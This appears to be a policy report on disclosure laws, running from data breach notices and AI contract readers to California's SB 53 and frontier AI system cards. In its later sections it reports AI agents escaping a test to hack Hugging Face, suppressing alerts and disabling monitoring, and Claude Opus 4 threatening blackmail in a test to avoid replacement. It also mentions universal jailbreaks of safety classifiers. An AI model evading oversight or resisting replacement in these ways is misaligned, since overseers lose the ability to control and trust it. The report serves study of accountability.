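*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, uses identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It estimates that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the effect on all identity theft would be around 2% (0.35 × 6.1%). Identity theft cost Americans about $56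 billion in 2005, so a 2% reduction would save more than $1 billion a year if the prevented thefts were of average size.

The estimate may be too low. People who receive a letter about a breach are more likely to check their accounts, notice a theft and report it, which would hide some of the reduction. The estimate could also be too high if the states that passed laws early were doing other things to fight fraud.

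The study also can't separate the possible causes. A customer who gets a letter can freeze her credit file. But a company that has to send a million letters knows that journalists, state officials and lawyers will hear about the breach, and it may spend more on security to avoid that.

### Software as everyone's reader

Few people could afford to have a lawyer read every contract they accept, but software might do it for almost nothing. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher use the term "smart readers" for language models that read contracts, disclosures and privacy policies on a consumer's behalf. A smart reader could explain a clause in plain language, pick out the terms that matter to a particular person, and compare a contract with others on the market. Much of consumer law assumes that people can't do these things, and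 Arbel and Becher argue that lawmakers will have to reconsider that assumption. They also warn that the software will make mistakes and that companies may learn to fool it.

Tests show that language models are useful but uneven readers. In *Large language models: a new approach for privacy policy analysis at scale* (2024), Rodriguez and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Llama 2 to identify which data practices a privacy policy disclosed. The best setup scored above 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed practices and wrongly identified ones. In early 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of commercial legal tools with lawyers. The best tool scored about 95% at answering questions about documents. But at reviewing and marking up changes to a contract, the best tool scored about 65% and lawyers about 80%.

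*ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on finding risky clauses in commercial contracts. Open models, which people can run on their own computers, were more likely than commercial ones to miss a relevant clause and report that the contract had none. This error is bad for consumers because it would make them more confident about signing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to how well today's software performs.

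A small error rate can matter over a whole contract. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of answering 20 questions about a contract without a mistake.

When harmful clauses are rare, even an accurate model can also give mostly false warnings. Suppose 20 contracts in 1,000 contain a serious trap, and a model catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless contracts. It will give 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 28% will be correct. People might then learn to ignore the software, just as they ignored certificate warnings in their browsers. If the model flagged only 1% of the harmless contracts, 66% of its warnings would be correct.

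Companies also adapt to automated readers, and the best evidence again comes from financial filings. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) treated a visitor to EDGAR as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Companies that could expect more of these downloads wrote reports that were easier for software to process, and trading began sooner after such reports came out. This kind of adaptation seems harmless and probably helps investors.

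Companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and many trading programs adopted it. Cao and colleagues compared companies that had many machine readers with those that had few. The two groups followed similar trends before 2011. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers used fewer words from the new list, but did not cut back in the same way on words from an older dictionary that researchers had long used to judge how people would read a text. Their managers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, according to voice-analysis software.

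This looks much more like an attempt to influence the software than a change in the companies' performance, since better results should have reduced negative words from both lists. It is also a reason to doubt the 88% from the earlier example, since many analysts using the same published word list can miss the same things.

A modern language model is harder to mislead by swapping one word for another, because it can use the context. But a company could still draft a clause, test it on popular models and keep the version the models describe most favorably. A consumer group could make this harder by using several models and keeping its questions secret. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether companies rewrite consumer contracts this way.

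### Where the route breaks down

Reading a disclosure costs money, which an investor can expect to recover only on a large enough holding. The average annual report in the *Lazy Prices* data had 44,430 words, which take about three hours to read at 250 words a minute. If an analyst's time costs $200 an hour, reading one report costs about $600. Suppose one report in 100 contains a warning that would save an investor 5% of a holding. Reading would then save an average of 0.05%, which exceeds the cost only on holdings above about $1.2 million. A pension fund may have that much in one company, but a person with $5,000 in the shares would lose money by paying for the reading.

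Nobody can make money by betting against a towing company's form. A magazine could rate such forms, but readers can share the ratings with people who haven't paid, so the magazine may not recover its costs. Credit rating agencies had this problem when investors paid for their ratings. Around 1970 they began charging the companies they rated, which solved the problem but gave them a reason to please those companies.

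Lawyers can recover what they spend on reading disclosures by bringing lawsuits, but the threat of being sued can lead companies to write longer documents for everyone else to read. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies add mostly bad news to their reports because shareholders usually sue over bad news that a company left out. They also cite Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits revised their cautionary language more, but did not remove it once the risk had fallen.

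Even a well-paid reader needs something to compare. Before 1934, an investor who saw a profit of $5 million but no sales figure couldn't tell whether the company had earned 10% on sales of $50 million or 1% on sales of $500 million. Written warnings are harder to compare than numbers because two companies can describe the same risk in very different terms.

A reader may also find a problem and be unable to do anything about it. American states regulated securities before 1934, but Binz and Graham explain that companies could easily move their legal base to a more lenient state and that states competed to attract them. Similarly, if a consumer contract requires each customer to take disputes to private arbitration individually, a lawyer who finds an unlawful $20 fee can't bring one case for all of them, and few customers will pursue $20 on their own. A regulator could still act, if it has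 the staff and considers the fee important enough.

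## What AI developers must publish, and who reads it

AI developers now write disclosures for two very different audiences. A one-line notice that someone is chatting with a machine is meant for that person, who will give it about as much time as a cookie banner. A 200-page account of whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon is meant for regulators and professional evaluators. Evidence on contracts and warnings is a fair guide to how well the one-line notice will work. The long document is closer to a company's annual report, so its usefulness depends mostly on whether enough specialists have the time and motive to read it.

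### Notices for ordinary users

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires companies that supply generators of text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can detect it, though generators already on the market got extra time. Anyone who publishes a deepfake for professional purposes must say that it is artificial. So must anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

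California spreads similar duties over several laws. A 2018 law forbids using a bot to deceive people about whether it is human in order to make a sale or win a vote. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must remind users they know are minors of this at least every three hours. Under SB 942, large providers of AI generators must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool to detect the marks.

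AB 2013, another California law, requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI. It covers systems released since January 2022, according to a digest of state legislation on the CalMatters website. The documentation must describe, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The EU requires a similar summary for general-purpose models. The disclosures are made to the public, but most chatbot users have little use for a list of datasets. A photographer who suspects that a company copied her pictures has a much better reason to read it, and so does her lawyer.

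### What the labels do

People seem to notice and believe AI labels when an experimenter shows them one. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

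Fatigue can't explain this result, because people took in the label and believed it. Their response isn't clearly a mistake either. An argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so somebody who judges it on its merits has no reason to care about the label. Conversations seem to work the same way. *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI model weakened people's false beliefs about as much whether or not they thought they were talking to a human expert.

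The source matters much more for a video, because people treat a video as evidence that something happened. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports three small experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first saw a warning that the video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty, including people who said they believed the warning. This failure is more worrying than the one with policy arguments, because the viewers who believed the warning knew they should ignore the video.

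Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested labels on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline "false". Labels about how a headline was made are therefore a poor substitute for labels about whether it is true. Suppose an AI label makes readers five percentage points less likely to believe any headline, and 80 of 100 labeled headlines are true. A reader who sees all 100 would avoid, on average, one false belief (5% of 20) and lose four true ones (5% of 80).

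None of these experiments followed people for months, so they probably show the labels at their most effective. A daily user of a chatbot will see the same notice hundreds of times, and the app-store warnings show how much less effective a message can become with repetition. But changing what people believe isn't the only reason to tell them they are talking to a machine. As with medical consent, someone who would have said the same things had they known it was a chatbot may still reasonably object to having been fooled.

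### What SB 53 requires

California's main law on technical disclosure, SB 53, requires developers to disclose information instead of regulating their conduct. It followed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated the most powerful models more directly. The state legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The result was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor and says that it relies on transparency to ensure safety.

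The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, so a company would need thousands of them to reach it in a few months. Companies whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have more duties. The table draws on two law-firm summaries, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

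| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year; report major changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | With each new or substantially changed model |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
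| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes |

The safety framework covers the whole company and has to explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, follows national and international standards, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and governs its own use of its models. The transparency report covers one model and, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, describes the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations and the measures taken to reduce risk. A system card can serve as this report if it includes all of that.

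The confidential documents go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mostly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only serious incidents require a report. The National Law Review's examples include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

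This definition might not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. That was a loss of control, but it isn't known to have injured anyone, so it would have had to be reported only if another part of the definition applied. In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked experts how to change the law so that incidents like this would count (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

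A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or does not report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. For a company that just passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share, so if the law changes what developers do, the fine is probably not the main reason.

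### Models that only the developer uses

The quarterly summaries exist because companies may rely on a model for months before the public hears of it. Developers now use their strongest models to write code, generate training data, and test other models. A faulty model could sabotage safety research or poison the data used to train its successor. System cards are usually published on release day, which is too late to warn anyone about these risks.

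SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary of internal use should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say the EU's code of practice has the same gap, and they propose a list of questions to fill it. The questions include how long the models usually work without a person steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Others cover how a developer has tested its safeguards, who can use the models, and how much of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones.

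Answers to these questions would be much easier to compare than a general description of risk. If a developer reported that people had reviewed 90% of the changes in March and 40% in September, an official could see the drop and ask why. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They worry that fuller publication could reveal commercial secrets and that a misaligned model could read about the safeguards and learn to evade them.

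### New York, Illinois and the EU

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same basic parts. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

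New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within New York's financial regulator to handle the reports. The office's staff may learn more from these filings than an emergency agency would, if it can hire people who understand the models.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. An analyst or reporter with only the published framework can notice that it is vague or that it contradicts last year's, but an auditor who can interview staff and inspect records can find out whether the company follows it.

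In the EU, developers give most of the detail to the regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk give their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Each model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in building or testing other models. These signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

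An evaluator in London can read a long public document because of California's law, while the AI Office may hold a fuller one that the evaluator never sees. Publication lets many people look for problems, but it encourages companies to leave out whatever they don't want rivals or hackers to know. A confidential report can include those details, but if the officials who receive it miss a problem, nobody else outside the company can catch it.

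### Where things stood in December 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent verification organizations to assess AI models and companies, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires AI developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and the requirement for auditors to register was not due to start until 2029. The executive order issued nine days later told state agencies to move faster.

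The order also led to recommendations, released on 18 November, that would go well beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Some of the proposals would tighten disclosure duties. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident and would have to reveal how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

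These were still proposals at the start of December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that legislators could introduce bills once they returned on 7 December, and that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to move quickly. The federal government may resist, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 discouraging states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports the objection of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

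Ben-Shahar and Schneider warned that disclosure takes the place of better regulation. California doesn't fit that pattern very well so far, since the governor was asking for standards and compulsory testing within a year of SB 53 taking effect. But it took a string of hacking incidents to prompt that request, and the legislature may still decide that transparency is enough.

### The audience that California had in mind

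The experts Newsom consulted set out the reasoning behind SB 53 a few months before he signed it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies reveal too little about important matters, including their training data, safety practices, pre-release testing and effects after release. They say greater transparency can make companies more accountable, encourage competition, increase public trust, and inform consumers, the public and future policymakers.

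Consumers are on that list, but the argument doesn't depend on their reading what companies publish. Publication is part of what the report calls a "trust but verify" approach. The company has the expertise, so it describes its own risks and safeguards, and other people then check the description. The report recommends legal protection for employees who speak up and for outsiders who test models in good faith. It also recommends a system for reporting harm after release, because even a well-designed policy won't prevent every accident.

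Policymakers are also an audience for these disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act early or act too late if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. On that view, the law could succeed even if no company behaved differently in its first year, as long as legislators learned what to require in the second. Wiener said in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, that it was too early to judge it.

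### Who has used the documents

State enforcers have made the clearest use of what developers publish. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites the company's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta compares such findings with the company's safety promises and calls those promises deceptive, the same approach the Federal Trade Commission took with Snapchat.

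But according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, so it doesn't appear to be an SB 53 case. The law firms' lists of what SB 53 requires do not include technical research papers, so OpenAI may have published some of this evidence by choice. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that every major developer faces the same problem. Suits like this may lead companies to publish less, just as deception cases may lead them to write vaguer privacy policies. This risk is a reason to make the most important disclosures compulsory.

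Bonta's office had already served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California's laws (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). An enforcer can use a subpoena to obtain documents that no company would post on its website, and published material helps the enforcer decide what to ask for.

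Government institutes and outside evaluators have found some of the most specific problems, mainly by getting access to more than the public documents. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Officials found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on almost any topic. The companies then used the results to strengthen the filters. David Rein of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic shared internal material and answered questions for the review.

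None of the testers could have found those weaknesses by reading a system card. They can still use the card to identify claims to test, and everyone else can use it as a record of the claims that the testers failed to confirm.

The companies hire these evaluators and decide how much they see. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, makes a similar point about contracts in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Credit rating agencies have the same problem. California's experts suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of the incentive to please the client.

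Watchdogs and journalists work from the published text. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety framework called for, which would breach SB 53. OpenAI denied it. The group could make the allegation only because it could compare the framework with the model's system card. In May 2025, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. News organizations around the world reported the test within days, so millions of people learned about it, though hardly any of them opened the card.

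Academics read disclosures to compare developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped create, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Such an index summarizes system cards much as a restaurant grade summarizes an inspector's notes, and it can reward a company for disclosing more than its rivals. But it measures openness, so a company with a dangerous model could still score well.

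There is less evidence that rivals, employees and investors use the documents, even though each has a motive to. Charnock and colleagues expect developers who want to be seen as the best in the field to improve their practices when a competitor shows better ones. They also warn that if one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, others may hurry to do the same. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured the size of either.

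Employees are in an unusually good position to use a safety framework, because they can see whether their employer follows it. An engineer who knows the company skipped a test it had promised to run can cite the framework when reporting it. SB 53 requires an internal channel for such reports and forbids retaliation, and the November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Much of this use will never become public, so a lack of public examples is only weak evidence that employees don't read the frameworks.

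The case that disclosure works is weakest for investors. Mining companies' shares fell when they announced that they had received a safety order for dangerous conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had no listed shares whose price could react to a system card. Their investors can also ask for private information. A researcher could still test whether investors react by looking at the share prices of listed frontier model developers in the days after a card reveals something bad, though many things besides AI safety move the share prices of companies that size.

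### Counting the reading hours

The strongest reason to think this audience escapes disclosure fatigue is that it has few documents to read and is made up of professionals. A rough estimate supports this. Suppose six developers each publish five system cards or similar reports a year, and each report is 200 pages long. At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 500-word page takes two minutes and a report takes six hours and 40 minutes. All 30 reports take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

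The length is realistic for the longest cards, though many are much shorter. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) has about 120 pages, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has about 240. The table shows how the total changes with different assumptions.

| Documents per year | 50 pages each | 100 pages each | 200 pages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
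| 30 | 50 hours | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| 60 | 100 hours | 200 hours | 400 hours |

Reading all the system cards would take 200 hours, not much less than the 244 that McDonald and Cranor estimated for reading a year's privacy policies. But one analyst can read the cards as part of a job and tell everyone else what is in them. At $200 an hour, this would cost $40,000, which a government institute or a large newspaper can afford.

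So the volume of text alone doesn't overwhelm specialists as it does consumers, but it could if the documents keep growing. Anthropic's cards doubled in length in 11 months. If 30 documents of 200 pages each doubled in length every year, reading them would take 1,600 hours after three years, which is close to a full-time job. Software can help by searching and comparing the cards, but it introduces the errors that language models make when they read contracts.

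Checking a developer's claims takes much longer than reading them. Rein spent three weeks testing part of one company's monitoring. At 40 hours a week, that is about 120 hours, enough time to read 18 cards of 200 pages each. A similar check for each of the 30 documents would take 3,600 hours, or two people working full time for a year, and would cover only one claim or system in each. Such checks also require scarce skills and access that the developer has to grant.

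Comparing documents adds more work. To see what has changed, a reader has to compare each new card with the same company's previous one. To find out whether one developer tests for a danger more thoroughly than another, the reader has to compare cards from companies that may use different tests and report the results differently. Thirty documents make 435 possible pairs, so someone also has to choose which comparisons are worth the time.

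The count also doesn't reflect when the reading has to be done. Companies usually publish a system card on the day they release the model, and a reporter who has to file that afternoon can't spend seven hours on it. If three companies release models in the same week, an evaluator has 20 hours of new reading before checking anything. Page 180 will probably get less attention than the summary. Few people are experts in all three of biology, computer security and AI training, so reading one card thoroughly may take three people.

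The confidential filings have the fewest readers. Six large developers reporting every three months would send California 24 summaries a year, plus any incident reports. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta put the number of known incidents at 80. If the state widened its definition to include them, the Office of Emergency Services could soon have more than one report a week to investigate. The office has begun to bring in specialists, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. It will also have to decide quickly which reports matter, since even experts stop responding when most of what reaches them is routine, as shown by the doctors who override most of their drug alerts.

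## Where frontier AI disclosures lose their effect

Even a specialist with time to read everything an AI developer publishes may learn little from it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps between disclosure laws and their aims. A specification gap means the law requires information that can't serve the law's stated goal. An enforcement gap means nobody makes sure companies publish the information or get it right. An impact gap means companies publish accurate information but nothing changes as a result.

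These critics do not oppose transparency. They include Rishi Bommasani, first author of the expert report behind SB 53, and Daniel Ho, who re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades.

### The gaps in training-data laws

Shen and colleagues examined the three gaps in laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers state whether their datasets include copyrighted or personal material. A photographer wants to know whether a model was trained on her own pictures. Developers often train on as much of the internet as they can, so most honest ones would have to answer yes to the law's broader question, and she would learn as little from that as a San Diego diner learned from an A in a restaurant window. To answer her question, a developer would have to let her submit a picture and tell her whether it was in the data. Shen and colleagues call this membership access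 and found no current policy that requires it.

Membership access would also be hard to get right. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. A model's output doesn't prove what was in its training data either, because a model can reproduce a passage it wasn't trained on by joining fragments of other texts. Even proof might not help the photographer if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission.

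Shen and colleagues examine the enforcement of food labels, which many people hold up as the model for AI disclosure. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still gave up random sampling, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels from 1998 to 2008. California's AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general could probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while the EU can fine companies millions of euros for breaking its transparency rules.

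An honest disclosure can cost a developer more than a missing one. American copyright law generally allows at least $750 in damages for each registered work infringed. If a disclosure led to a successful suit over 1,000 books, the developer would pay at least $750,000, or 300 times the penalty for a single violation of the disclosure law. A developer that fears such suits has good reason to disclose as little as it can.

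Even a full and accurate summary of training data may not change how companies collect it. Customers who dislike a developer's practices need another model to switch to, but the alternatives may have been trained on much the same material. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. When American food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring sesame is less risky than failing to declare a trace of it. Similarly, a developer can truthfully write that it used "publicly available online content" without giving a photographer any way to know whether their work was included.

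Shen and colleagues recommend a common format, a named enforcement agency with enough funding, and rules designed to help intermediaries such as journalists and academics interpret the data. These measures would also help with safety documents, which have some of the same problems.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

SB 53 treats a developer's safety framework as a standard that outsiders can hold the developer to. That works only if the framework contains commitments definite enough to break. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and gave the passage and reasoning behind each score.

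The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the group's best practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
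| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Low scores against the nuclear power benchmark are not surprising, because that industry had decades to develop its standards. The peer ceiling is harder for companies to dismiss, because at least one competitor has already made each commitment in it. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could copy other industries without any new science, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

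Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. If a company promises only to avoid unacceptable risk, no result can show that it broke its word. Proposition 65 at least sets a numerical threshold for cancer risk, which scientists can test and critics can call too high. Most frameworks also use "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and several measure risk relative to what competitors have already released.

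Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility may be sensible when the science is unsettled, but they conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They graded what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

### Why system cards are hard to compare

Specialists often learn most by comparing documents, as investors do with company accounts. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, which hosts models from developers of every size, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38.

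Inconsistent section names make it hard to find out what a document leaves out. A researcher who finds no section called "Intended use" must read the whole card to tell whether the developer omitted the subject or put it under another heading. Doing this for a hundred cards takes weeks. But most of the sample came from ordinary developers, so the 947 section names are better evidence about AI documentation in general than about the few companies that SB 53 covers.

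Software can handle much of the naming problem. Mamirov and colleagues grouped similar headings automatically, then had three language models search for each topic and vote on how fully the developer had covered it. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. A few large developers, including Anthropic, scored about 80%, while Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 34%. The two scores are compatible because a developer can describe its tests thoroughly without promising to act on the results. The Atlas measures whether a developer's documents cover a topic in detail, and the framework grading by Stelling and colleagues measures what the company has committed to do.

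Differences in content are a harder problem than differences in headings. Among the five frontier models, Meta's documents for Llama 4 emphasized its environmental footprint, OpenAI's for GPT-5 emphasized attacks by outside testers, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 went into the most detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own. Results under the same heading may not be comparable either. Suppose one company reports that 5% of attempts to get past its safeguards succeeded, and another reports 12%. If the first used a fixed list of 1,000 prompts and the second hired experts for three weeks, the second company's model may well be safer. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 standard fields that software can read. These fields would make omissions obvious, but comparing risks would also require companies to run some of the same tests.

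### Who checks what developers publish

SB 53 requires developers to publish claims about their safety but doesn't require anyone to check those claims regularly. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had provided for third-party audits. He left them out of SB 53, but Broadband Breakfast reported that he said in February 2026 they could eventually return under the next governor. Shen and colleagues argue that the transparency required by AB 2013 is useful only if somebody can audit and enforce it, and the same argument applies to SB 53.

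Defenders of mandated disclosure can reply that lying is risky even without audits. A materially false statement can bring the $1 million penalty, and any employee, rival or hacked company that knows a public statement is false can contradict it. These risks give a company a reason to have its lawyers check a system card before publication, which is also a form of verification.

How much the penalty deters false statements depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 5%, the expected penalty for a false statement is $50,000 (0.05 × $1 million). A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than three minutes. Damage to its reputation or a suit under other laws could cost it far more. But the National Law Review notes that SB 53 gives no private right to sue for noncompliance, although employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting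 a danger.

The law also works best against specific statements. A claim that "an outside team tested the model for 200 hours" is easy to prove false, while "we take appropriate measures" is nearly impossible to disprove. Stelling and colleagues write that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

The known accusations under SB 53 concern missing safeguards and missing documents. After its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This kind of violation is the easiest for an outsider to spot, because it only requires checking whether a promised document was published.

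By early December 2026, no court appeared to have found any developer in breach of SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Wiener called a mistake.

The state's suit over that attack gives some idea of how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. The state claims that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. If the claim is right, an analyst who had read everything OpenAI published would have underestimated the problem. However, OpenAI and the state may be counting different things as a loss of control, and no court has examined the claim yet.

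Even a subpoena may produce little beyond what is already public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

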